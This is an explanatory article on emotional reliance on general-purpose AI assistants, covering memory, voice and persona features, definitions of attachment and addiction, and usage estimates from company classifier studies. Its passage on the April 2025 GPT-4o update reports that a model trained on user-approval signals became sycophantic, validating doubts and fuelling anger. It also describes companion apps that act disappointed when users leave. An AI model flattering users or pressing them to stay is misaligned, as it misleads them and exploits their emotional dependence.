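# Emotional Reliance on General-Purpose AI Assistants

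## General-purpose assistants and companion apps

Emotional reliance on an AI assistant means depending on a chatbot for comfort or connection so heavily that losing it would distress the user, or that it displaces other people or activities. General-purpose assistants are chatbots that answer written or spoken requests on almost any subject and that companies don't sell as a friend or partner. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. People use them to draft letters, debug code and revise for exams, and some of the same people tell them about a divorce or a bad night. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so a habit found in only a small share of users can still involve millions of people.

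Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots that companies build and sell for friendship, romance or role-play. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues noted in *Digital Companionship* (2025) that researchers have typically studied either assistants or companions, assuming that a tool and a friend are different products with different users. The accuracy of that assumption depends partly on how companies make these systems.

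### From language model to assistant

Assistants and present-day companion apps both run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings developers adjust until it predicts text well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of these models into stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent way of responding. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions in the same style.

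An assistant's manner comes from post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines OpenAI's procedure. The company first trains the base model further on ideal answers written by people and by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of "reward signals", and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

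This procedure can train a model's tone as readily as its arithmetic. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, argued in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that how "alive" a model feels to users depends a lot on post-training: which examples the company reinforces, what tone it prefers and what boundaries it sets. A later section covers why rewards based on human preference tend to produce flattery.

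Developers also steer a finished model with a system prompt, written instructions that precede the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Changing the prompt is a quick way to alter the model's behavior. When OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT too eager to please, staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

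Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other software. A company can use the same model in a homework helper and a simulated girlfriend, changing only the instructions and the features around it.

### Memory, voice, persona and availability

Without memory, a chatbot starts each conversation from nothing. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save facts such as an upcoming trip to Singapore, mostly when the user asked it to. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws material from past chats without any request. The company then rebuilt the memory feature around that process, in an upgrade that Bonifacic (2026) covered in *ChatGPT's memory is getting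 better, especially if you're on the free tier* on 4 June 2026. The newer version also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one, and lets users read and correct a summary of the stored information.

The process works on whatever people talk about, so it can draw on conversations about a dying parent as well as the camera equipment, vegetarian meals and hotel rooms in OpenAI's examples. By April 2025, GeekWire reported, Gemini also offered a similar memory to paying subscribers, and Amazon was bringing one to its Alexa+ assistant.

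General-purpose assistants gained voice features in the same period. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a model that could speak aloud, and saw some users talk to it as if to someone they were close to. One told it "This is our last day together", according to AllSides' article of that name (2024). A few remarks during testing show that such talk occurs, but not how often. OpenAI was concerned that users could become dependent on the model because it combined two ordinary features, completing tasks for a user and remembering details about them, neither of which involves a romantic character. Microsoft also added voice to Copilot, with the stated aim of making it feel "more human", as Hyde reported in *Copilot adds voice and vision capabilities in latest update from Microsoft*.

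Persona settings let users choose how an assistant talks to them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists ChatGPT's base styles as Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm on 19 December 2025, going by the date of Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The company's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, demonstrates them with a request for job-interview tips. The warmer reply opens with "You've got this" and recommends preparing a few strong stories, practising out loud and being curious about the team. The cooler one recommends company research, practised responses and relevant examples. The advice is much the same, but the warmer reply sounds more as if somebody is rooting for the applicant.

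A chatbot needs no special design to be available at three in the morning, and it can keep discussing the same subject indefinitely. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users and interviewed 30. Half of those surveyed used ChatGPT and half used Replika, all for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance" attracted people to both products. No human friend has either quality, which suggests that a chatbot's appeal does not depend only on how well it imitates a person.

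### What companion apps add

*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) defines AI companions partly by their form, an avatar that users customise to resemble a partner, and partly by their marketing, which promises friendship, emotional support or romance. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes how companions can also act as mentors or family members, and how many apps let users choose a background and a voice. Replika, launched in 2017, is the standard example. Users name the character, shape its avatar and specify the relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. They can then hold voice calls with it or keep several characters at once. According to figures collected by Manoli and colleagues, Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024.

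Some companion apps do more than offer a character. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites research on companions that simulate empathy or act disappointed when the user leaves. There is no comparable reason for a general-purpose assistant to protest when a user ends a session after getting help with a spreadsheet formula.

Companion apps and general-purpose assistants also differ in their business models, though less than in their marketing. A companion app sells the relationship itself, so its maker benefits directly when the bond lasts. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Makers of general-purpose assistants say they do not optimise for engagement. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by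 time spent or clicks, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, wrote of Copilot that "we're not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time".

These are companies describing their own motives, and OpenAI's post gives a reason to treat such accounts with caution. The company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that satisfied users will subscribe long term. Someone who returns every evening for comfort counts as a returning user, just like someone who returns for help with invoices. A company may therefore earn money from users' attachment even if it doesn't want to encourage it.

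### Four meanings of "not designed as a companion"

Axios writes in *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "aren't designed to be companions", but that people have formed companion-like relationships with them anyway. The companies call such relationships rare.

The pattern is much older than these products. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) says that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the early 1960s as a platform for research on human-machine conversation. He gave it the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can plead ignorance of a topic and still keep the patient talking. A replaceable script of language rules defined this personality, as *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) explains. People nonetheless believed that the program understood their problems, and *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) records that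 this belief shocked Weizenbaum more than anything else about ELIZA's success.

"Not designed as a companion" can be a claim about the provider's stated purpose, its marketing, what the training rewarded, or what the system can do. These claims are independent, so some can be true of a product while others are false, and ChatGPT is a clear example.

OpenAI says that people should use ChatGPT to make progress, learn something or solve a problem, "and then get back to your life". Jang wrote that the default personality should be warm and thoughtful "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had updated the Model Spec to say explicitly that the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. By its stated purpose, ChatGPT is not a companion, but that purpose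 does include emotional support. OpenAI's examples of good use include a pep talk before a hard conversation with one's boss and a sounding board for someone who feels stuck. OpenAI distinguishes this support from an emotional bond, but a user may not notice moving from one to the other.

ChatGPT's marketing also places it among the general-purpose assistants. Manoli and colleagues classify it as a product that OpenAI markets for a broad range of productivity tasks. But marketing can change while the product stays largely the same, as happened with Copilot. Microsoft introduced it in 2023 as an assistant embedded across its software, and by April 2025 executives were calling it "your AI companion", as Campus Technology's *Copilot Updates Aim to Make AI More Personal* (2025) reported. In *Your AI Companion*, Microsoft called memory essential to a true companion and said Copilot would remember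 details such as the name of the user's dog. The same announcement advertised price comparisons, ticket booking and multi-step research. Copilot still belongs with the general-purpose assistants, even though its advertising shares the word "companion" with Replika's, because Microsoft offers it for all those tasks and does not sell it as a partner or a friend to role-play with.

General-purpose assistants and companion apps can be trained on similar signals. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI later judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting flattery, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The updated model validated doubts and fuelled anger, and OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the resulting concerns. OpenAI had not set out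 to reward friendship, but user approval is also a signal that a companion app would collect. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* describes one such app that selected its replies using a dataset of user up-votes. The comparison is limited because the faulty version was in general use for only a few days, the ratings were one signal among several, and OpenAI says it has since changed how it uses feedback. Still, an update can change what the training rewards without any change to the assistant's stated purpose or marketing. OpenAI also acknowledged that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people had increasingly begun to ask for it.

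ChatGPT has the capabilities to serve as a companion. It can recall what a user said, mirror the user's tone and, in Jang's phrase, "offer what reads as empathy". Manoli and colleagues list memory and voice calls among the features that Replika uses to deepen companionship, and ChatGPT also has memory and spoken conversation. It lacks an avatar and a menu of relationship types by default, but a user can make up for much of that with a sentence or two of instructions.

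A spokesperson who says ChatGPT is not designed as a companion and a critic who says it obviously works as one can both be right. Laws on companion chatbots also differ in which of these meanings of "companion" they use.

### Does the category predict the relationship?

Scholars disagree about how to distinguish assistants from companions. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) observes that the two overlap in use and increasingly run on the same underlying software, and concludes that a companion is distinguished by its relational purpose and the configuration that serves it. Knox and colleagues instead define a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, "regardless of its designer's intention". On their definition, ChatGPT can be a companion for one person and only a tool for another, so a product's category is not enough to determine whether it is a companion. The first definition keeps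 companions as a product category, but it leaves open how people will use products outside that category.

Whether a product is an assistant or a companion app seems to partly predict how people use it. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier work in which users of assistants, unlike users of companion chatbots, tended to see a clear boundary between themselves and the AI and to treat the exchange as a transaction. In their own survey, people generally used ChatGPT for productivity and Replika for social and emotional purposes, as expected, but some used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant. The survey cannot show how common this is because the researchers recruited only heavy users, partly from online groups devoted to each chatbot. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that people sometimes form relationships with non-companion systems unintentionally while using them for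 productivity, and *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes the boundary between productivity assistants and emotional companions as blurred.

Even if a product's category correlates strongly with how people relate to it, the product may not be the cause. People who want a companion will tend to download a companion app, so a difference between Replika users and ChatGPT users may reflect who chose each product more than how the product affected them. Manoli and colleagues warn against inferring a type of person from a choice of chatbot. A category can also predict the typical user well and still miss many others. If, hypothetically, 3% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users came to treat ChatGPT as a companion, that would be 36 million people, more than the user count Replika had reached by August 2024, all using a product that OpenAI describes as a tool. The central question is therefore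 whether a product's category predicts how people relate to it well enough for a parent, a clinician or a legislature to rely on it.

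## What counts as emotional reliance

Testing whether a product's category predicts how people relate to it requires first deciding which relationships to count. The research literature makes this difficult. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 peer-reviewed publications on conversational AI and warned that labels such as trust, reliance, attachment and dependence refer to different processes.

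### Five overlapping terms

Affective use means turning to a chatbot for emotional support, personal advice or company, whether or not any reliance follows. Someone who asks Claude for encouragement before a job interview and never does so again has made affective use of it without coming to rely on it.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular chatbot or model, and it may or may not harm the user. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, Reddit users mourned the old model as a "friend", a "mother" and a "creative partner", as Cheong, Chen and colleagues recount in *Emotional Reliance on AI*. Attachment can also form without affective use, as when a novelist grows fond of a model that has only edited her chapters.

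People rely emotionally on a chatbot when losing it would distress them or when using it displaces other people and activities. This reliance always involves some affective use, but it does not require attachment to a particular chatbot. For example, a man who calms himself every night by typing to whichever chatbot is free may not care whether he uses ChatGPT or Gemini, but he may be badly shaken if he can't use either.

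Problematic use is use that a person cannot control, that crowds out the rest of life, or that continues despite real harm. It need not be emotional. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study by its researchers of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared that they were. One of the three main patterns was information-seeking in an endless loop of questions and answers. The other two were role-play and emotional attachment.

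Over-trust means accepting a chatbot's advice when it is wrong or when the user has good reason to check it. A taxpayer who copies a false figure from Copilot has over-trusted it without feeling anything towards it, while someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort every night may ignore all its advice. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that over-trust has a fairly clear threshold, which is whether the user accepted a wrong output. Comfort has no such test, so setting a threshold by intensity alone would mean deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much.

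### OpenAI's working definition

In October 2025, OpenAI made emotional reliance one of three priorities in its work on sensitive conversations, alongside self-harm and emergencies such as psychosis or mania. Its working definition distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Clinicians helped the company decide what unhealthy attachment looks like and how ChatGPT should respond to it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

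OpenAI's description of emotional reliance is narrower than depending on a chatbot enough to be distressed by losing it. A woman who would be distraught without ChatGPT, but who still sees her friends and gets to work on time, would probably fall outside it. So might a man who has no attachment to any one model. The nar­rower description is useful in practice because a company that intervened in every comforting conversation would interrupt many harmless ones. But a count of users who fit it will leave out some people who depend heavily on the product and have not yet been harmed by it.

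### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists usually measure emotional reliance by asking people to rate statements about themselves. In a 2025 trial of ChatGPT, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used four questionnaires, on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use.

The eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale measured loneliness. People rate statements such as "I lack companionship" from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and the short version's developers tested it on university students. The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measured socialising. One item is "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?", scored from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more). Its developers validated it on older people living at home in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. It is suited to detecting isolation in old age, but it is not sensitive enough for a month-long study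 of working adults, whose contact with relatives will mostly stay the same over that time.

The researchers scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5 on the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale. Psychologists in Spain wrote that scale about dependence on other people, so applying it to a chatbot assumes that the two kinds of dependence are similar. Other researchers have borrowed from the study of addiction. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 303 users of AI companions, includes the concept of withdrawal, defined as unpleasant feelings when an activity stops or suddenly shrinks. Other questionnaires were written specifically for chatbots. One of these, the LLM-D12, which its developers tested on 526 people in the UK, has separate scores for dependence on a model to get tasks done and dependence on it as a relationship. That separation matters for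 general-purpose assistants because a programmer may be unable to work without Claude but not miss its company.

The trial also scored problematic use from 1 to 5. Scales of problematic use rely on signs of lost control. For example, one item in a survey covered in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* described trying and failing to cut back. The researchers measured emotional attachment separately, as the strength of the bond people felt, and used statements such as "I think AI is alive" to measure the tendency to see AI as human. Someone can therefore score high on attachment and low on problematic use.

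The choice of questionnaire can change a study's conclusion. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Social chatbot use predicted later loneliness when it was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when it was measured with a broader scale of social connection.

### The dispute over "addiction"

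The UBC researchers compared the Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction. These are salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect), withdrawal, mood modification, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse after trying to stop. Karen Shen, the first author, called the paper the first to make a strong case for AI addiction. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) also favour an addiction framework, partly because they think intensive use could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis.

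Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, reject the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" as it stands because they see too little evidence that users suffer serious consequences or stop functioning normally. There is also no official diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of how studies define problematic AI use, found that researchers adapt criteria from gaming, social media and internet use. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, also does not treat such use as an established disorder.

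The critics have the stronger case for now. The Reddit posts deserve attention because they show that some people recognise relapse and conflict in their own use, but these people had already called themselves addicted or worried that they were. Their posts cannot show how often heavy users lose control, or whether a clinician would agree with their description. The borrowed addiction criteria are also hard to apply to useful activities. An office worker who uses Copilot all day, uses it more each month and gets irritable during an outage would seem to show salience, tolerance and withdrawal, but may simply need it to do their job.

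A critical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of technologies. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. They assessed the studies against strict definitions of attachment and addiction, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Seeking reassurance or a better mood is not enough to count as addiction, which requires that a person lose control, put the habit ahead of other priorities, or continue despite conflict and harm.

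The reviewers concluded that, by those standards, the 12 studies showed meaningful bonds but neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. But feeling supported is not the same as having a secure base, and it doesn't show whether a student could stop using the chatbot. The reviewers also objected that researchers group together very different machines, such as animal-like care robots and apps built on language models.

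The review may not be exhaustive, and the records of its original database search did not survive, so the team had to verify each included study against published records. Its conclusion is also limited to what 12 studies demonstrated up to 2025. Some users may be attached in the full sense without anyone having measured it properly yet.

### The case for attachment theory

Some researchers think attachment theory fits these bonds well. *Human-AI attachment* describes a view that a robust attachment exists when someone seeks out an AI while upset, consistently finds safety or comfort in it, and shows marked distress at separation. Impram and Szabo applied a standard close to this one, so much of the disagreement is about the evidence. Other definitions are looser. Hwang and colleagues use one in which people form attachments when they perceive a partner as safe and reliable, which could also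 cover ordinary trust in a business such as a bank.

The best evidence of attachment comes from how users react to losing an AI companion or assistant. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems after the companion app Soulmate shut down. The mourning for GPT-4o suggests that losing a general-purpose assistant can cause similar reactions. However, distress at separation is only one of the four attachment functions, and people who post about a loss are not a representative sample of everyone who experienced one.

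Attachment theory may be useful even if people's bonds with AI don't meet its strict definition of attachment. Researchers have used it to build a questionnaire about relationships with AI, the EHARS, which could distinguish people who crave reassurance from people who keep their distance. The results show that a framework for human relationships may also describe how people deal with a chatbot, though Neuroscience News notes that they do not show that humans are forming genuine attachments to AI. OpenAI found that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment in their relationships were more likely to experience negative effects from chatbot use, so the theory may help predict who is at risk.

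### Separating reliance from over-reliance

Starting from what people type, Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation. Defined this way, it is close to affective use, and they don't regard it as a problem in itself. Emotional over-reliance is reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive over time, or that reduces a person's autonomy.

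One taxonomy lists 14 behaviours associated with over-reliance and, separately, 35 harms that can arise from the relationship. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers check whether the behaviours and harms occur together instead of assuming it. Annotators applied both lists to 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, after the researchers removed purely role-play transcripts. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and at least one harm in 10.5%.

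The 63.2% figure is not a rate of over-reliance. The two most common behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all recorded instances. Confiding in a chatbot is ordinary affective use. Only 22 of the 1,711 instances involved the behaviours closest to the paper's own definition of over-reliance: claiming that only the AI would do, having no need to talk to others, and returning compulsively. Compulsive return appeared once, but the data may have been too limited to show it, since half of the people whose records had usable timestamps had no more than two sessions.

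The two lists also overlap. "Dependency" and "attachment" make up 24 of the 117 harms recorded, so some of the link between reliance and harm may come from counting much the same thing twice. Every conversation also came from a companion chatbot. Replika is sold as a companion, so treating it as one is ordinary use, but talking to ChatGPT the same way might be a stronger sign of reliance. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to general-purpose assistants, though the distinction between relying on a chatbot and being unable to do without it still applies reasonably well.

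### Four test cases

Suppose a woman has a terrible day and vents to ChatGPT one night until two in the morning. This is affective use. Several of the 14 behaviours could appear in the transcript, but nothing suggests that she would miss the chatbot or that it has replaced anyone. However, the first night of a long habit would look the same. Lindahl (2026) similarly writes in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that unhealthy attachments to general-purpose tools can develop gradually and that the early signs are hard to identify.

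If a programmer thanks the model after every bug fix, that alone is not evidence of affective use, let alone emotional reliance. Hwang and colleagues cite research from the 1980s and 1990s in which people were polite to computers without thinking about it. The programmer might still have a different problem, such as shipping code he hasn't read, but his politeness is not evidence either way.

A widower who talks to Claude every evening and also sees his close friends every week is hard to classify. He probably doesn't count as emotionally reliant under OpenAI's definition, since his attachment is not exclusive and has not harmed him. He might in the broader sense, which requires only that losing the conversations would distress him, but losing his friends, his dog or the radio might distress him too. How often he talks to Claude doesn't settle the question. *Companionship-oriented conversational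 AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. We would need to know how he copes on an evening when the service is down, and whether he still needs it in two years. Even if he does rely on Claude, that would not show that it harms him.

The last case is a wife who used to tell her husband about her worries and now tells Gemini. If the chatbot has taken his place, this is emotional reliance by displacement, even if she uses it only twice a week and would not mind losing it. A questionnaire could easily miss it, because she still sees her husband every day and may not feel lonely. The order of events also matters, and a single survey or transcript may not show it. She may have stopped confiding in him a year before she opened the app, because he mocked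 her or was ill, in which case Gemini filled a gap it did not create. Few people would call it a symptom of anything if she had turned to her sister instead.

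## How many people use assistants for emotional support

Most published figures measure affective use, and few are meant to measure emotional reliance. A company can see the messages people send its chatbot, but those messages rarely show whether someone would be distressed without it or whom they have stopped calling. The figures range from well under 1% to nearly 80%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

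### Figures for Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations, which remained after a sample of 1 million from March and April 2026 was filtered for unique users. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to a crush. Of these guidance conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

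This 6% includes people deciding how to pay off a credit card and may leave out people who only want to talk about a bad day, so it does not measure the rate of emotional support. Relationship questions made up about 0.7% of the sample.

A year earlier, Anthropic had measured emotional use more directly in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which covers about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025. The researchers set aside requests to produce content, such as blog posts and stories, and counted conversations in which people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play to meet an emotional or psychological need. These made up 2.9% of the total. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%, which Anthropic says reflects Claude's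 training to discourage it. Anthropic changed both the behaviour it counted and the way it sampled between the two studies, so affective use of Claude did not necessarily double.

Microsoft's figure is narrower because it covers only health conversations. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, sorted more than 500,000 of these conversations from January 2026 by purpose and found that 3.9% concerned emotional wellbeing. That 3.9% is a smaller share of all Copilot use, but the sample may have missed some emotional conversations, such as one about a breakup, if Microsoft's software filed them under a topic other than health. Within the 3.9%, the largest group of people wanted to understand their own emotional or behavioural difficulties, and about one in eight wanted support with something they were going through. The share rose in the evening and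 at night. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest this is because people's moods tend to worsen as the day goes on, they have more time to reflect, and professional help is harder to reach.

Microsoft's *It's About Time*, a review of Copilot use in 2025, describes a rise in requests for advice on relationships, decisions and life planning. It drew on more than 37 million conversations, according to Business Today's *New Microsoft report reveals AI is becoming a digital confidant* (2025).

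The largest study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. It classified messages from a representative sample of use up to July 2025, which the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School puts at about 1.1 million conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use. Only 1.9% of all messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% involved games or role-play, according to the United Nations University.

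The 1.9% figure may understate affective use, because each message received only one of 24 topics. If a man asks for a better sleep routine because his divorce keeps him awake, his message could easily count as health advice.

OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 comes closest to measuring reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an estimated 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the two groups may overlap. OpenAI called these initial estimates and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved. None of these company figures covers Gemini.

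### How a classifier labels a conversation

The companies produced these figures with classifiers, largely without anyone reading the conversations. In these studies, a classifier is a language model that receives a transcript, a question about it and a short list of permitted answers. The best-documented figures come from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab study whose questionnaires appeared in the previous section.

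Their system has five broad classifiers and 20 narrower ones. Software first discards any conversation that is not in English. The broad classifiers then check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If one of them returns a yes, the system runs the narrower classifiers linked to it. One of these checks whether the assistant used a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". For each classifier, the model outputs yes, no or unsure, and the system stores that answer but not the conversation. The model is instructed to ignore the content of any fiction the user is writing, so a lonely character should not cause the user to be classified as lonely.

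Microsoft added a step in which software removed names, addresses and similar details, and a language model then wrote a short English summary of each conversation. The later analysis used these summaries. This protects privacy, but a summary can lose a conversation's tone even when it keeps the topic.

Some classifier errors come from the wording of the question the classifier is given. Phang and colleagues' test for affectionate language includes appreciation, such as "Thank you for being here", so it may count people who are only being polite. Their test for distress when the chatbot is unavailable includes frustration when the chatbot fails "to serve the user's purpose". A programmer frustrated with ChatGPT during an outage could meet that description without being emotionally attached to the chatbot.

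Classifiers that check each message separately, and flag a conversation if any message tests positive, are also more likely to wrongly flag long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so these errors are more common among the people researchers most want to understand.

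Phang and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how often a fixed number of messages, *K*, drawn at random from a conversation would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation of *N* messages with *m* flagged, the score is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. When they tested the correction on data from their controlled trial, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole, which avoids the message-by-message version of the problem.

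Rare behaviour is even harder to count. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 1,500 of a million users had a heightened attachment, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones. A company that counted those flags would overestimate the number of such users more than sevenfold. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the other users, about 1,000 of its roughly 2,350 flags would be mistaken.

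OpenAI's post doesn't give error rates for its 0.15% estimate. If the estimate is a simple count of flagged users, the false-alarm rate must be very low, since false alarms can't exceed the total flagged, but they could still make up a large part of that total. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

Researchers check classifiers against human judgement, but people also disagree about how to classify emotional conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that three people labelled 100 conversations. They agreed with Claude 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation, but 84.3% of the time on which type of emotional conversation it was, if any. Users had chosen to share these conversations, for example by submitting feedback, so they may not be typical. Chatterji and colleagues checked their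 classifiers against a public collection of chatbot conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that they used only 149 of these, and that the human annotators often disagreed with one another. These checks can show that emotional conversations are a small minority, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 1.9% from 2.9%.

### A few users account for much of the emotional talk

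An average can hide people whose use is very unusual, so Phang and colleagues separately studied heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. From late 2024, they enrolled anyone who ranked among the feature's top 1,000 users on any day, measured by messages sent, and followed them for the rest of the study. They compared these power users with randomly chosen voice users.

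OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which makes the sample sound much larger than it was. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, or roughly a dozen labels per conversation.

Power users of ChatGPT triggered every classifier for emotional use more often than the comparison group did, in some cases more than twice as often. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the typical user triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations or not at all. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations.

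The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for seeking support may not be the same people as the top tenth for affectionate language. The result also does not mean that a tenth of all ChatGPT users rely on it, because these 6,000 people were already among the heaviest users of one feature, which may attract people who want an emotional exchange. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations did, although the collaboration's randomised trial found no clear sign that voice itself caused the difference.

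Among power users active on at least 14 days, emotional cues mostly held steady or declined over time, but became more frequent for a small group. Some decline is to be expected, because people entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use. The researchers could not tell whether the increases came from the model's behaviour or from something in the users' lives, such as a bereavement.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed both groups in November 2024 through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. They received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users and 2,333 from the comparison group. The 11 questions included whether people considered ChatGPT a friend, whether it had helped them through difficult emotional situations and whether losing access would upset them. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than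 talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held those views.

The survey responses may not represent voice users in general, because people chose whether to answer and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although the voice feature had launched on phones. The responses do provide some evidence that the classifiers work. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend sought support and expressed affection in a larger share of their conversations.

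### What people report in surveys

Surveys produce much higher figures. In May 2026, Axios reported a survey of people in the US and the UK by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. Nearly 80% of respondents aged 18 to 34 had some experience using AI chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% felt emotionally attached, even among people aged 25 to 34, the age group with the highest rate.

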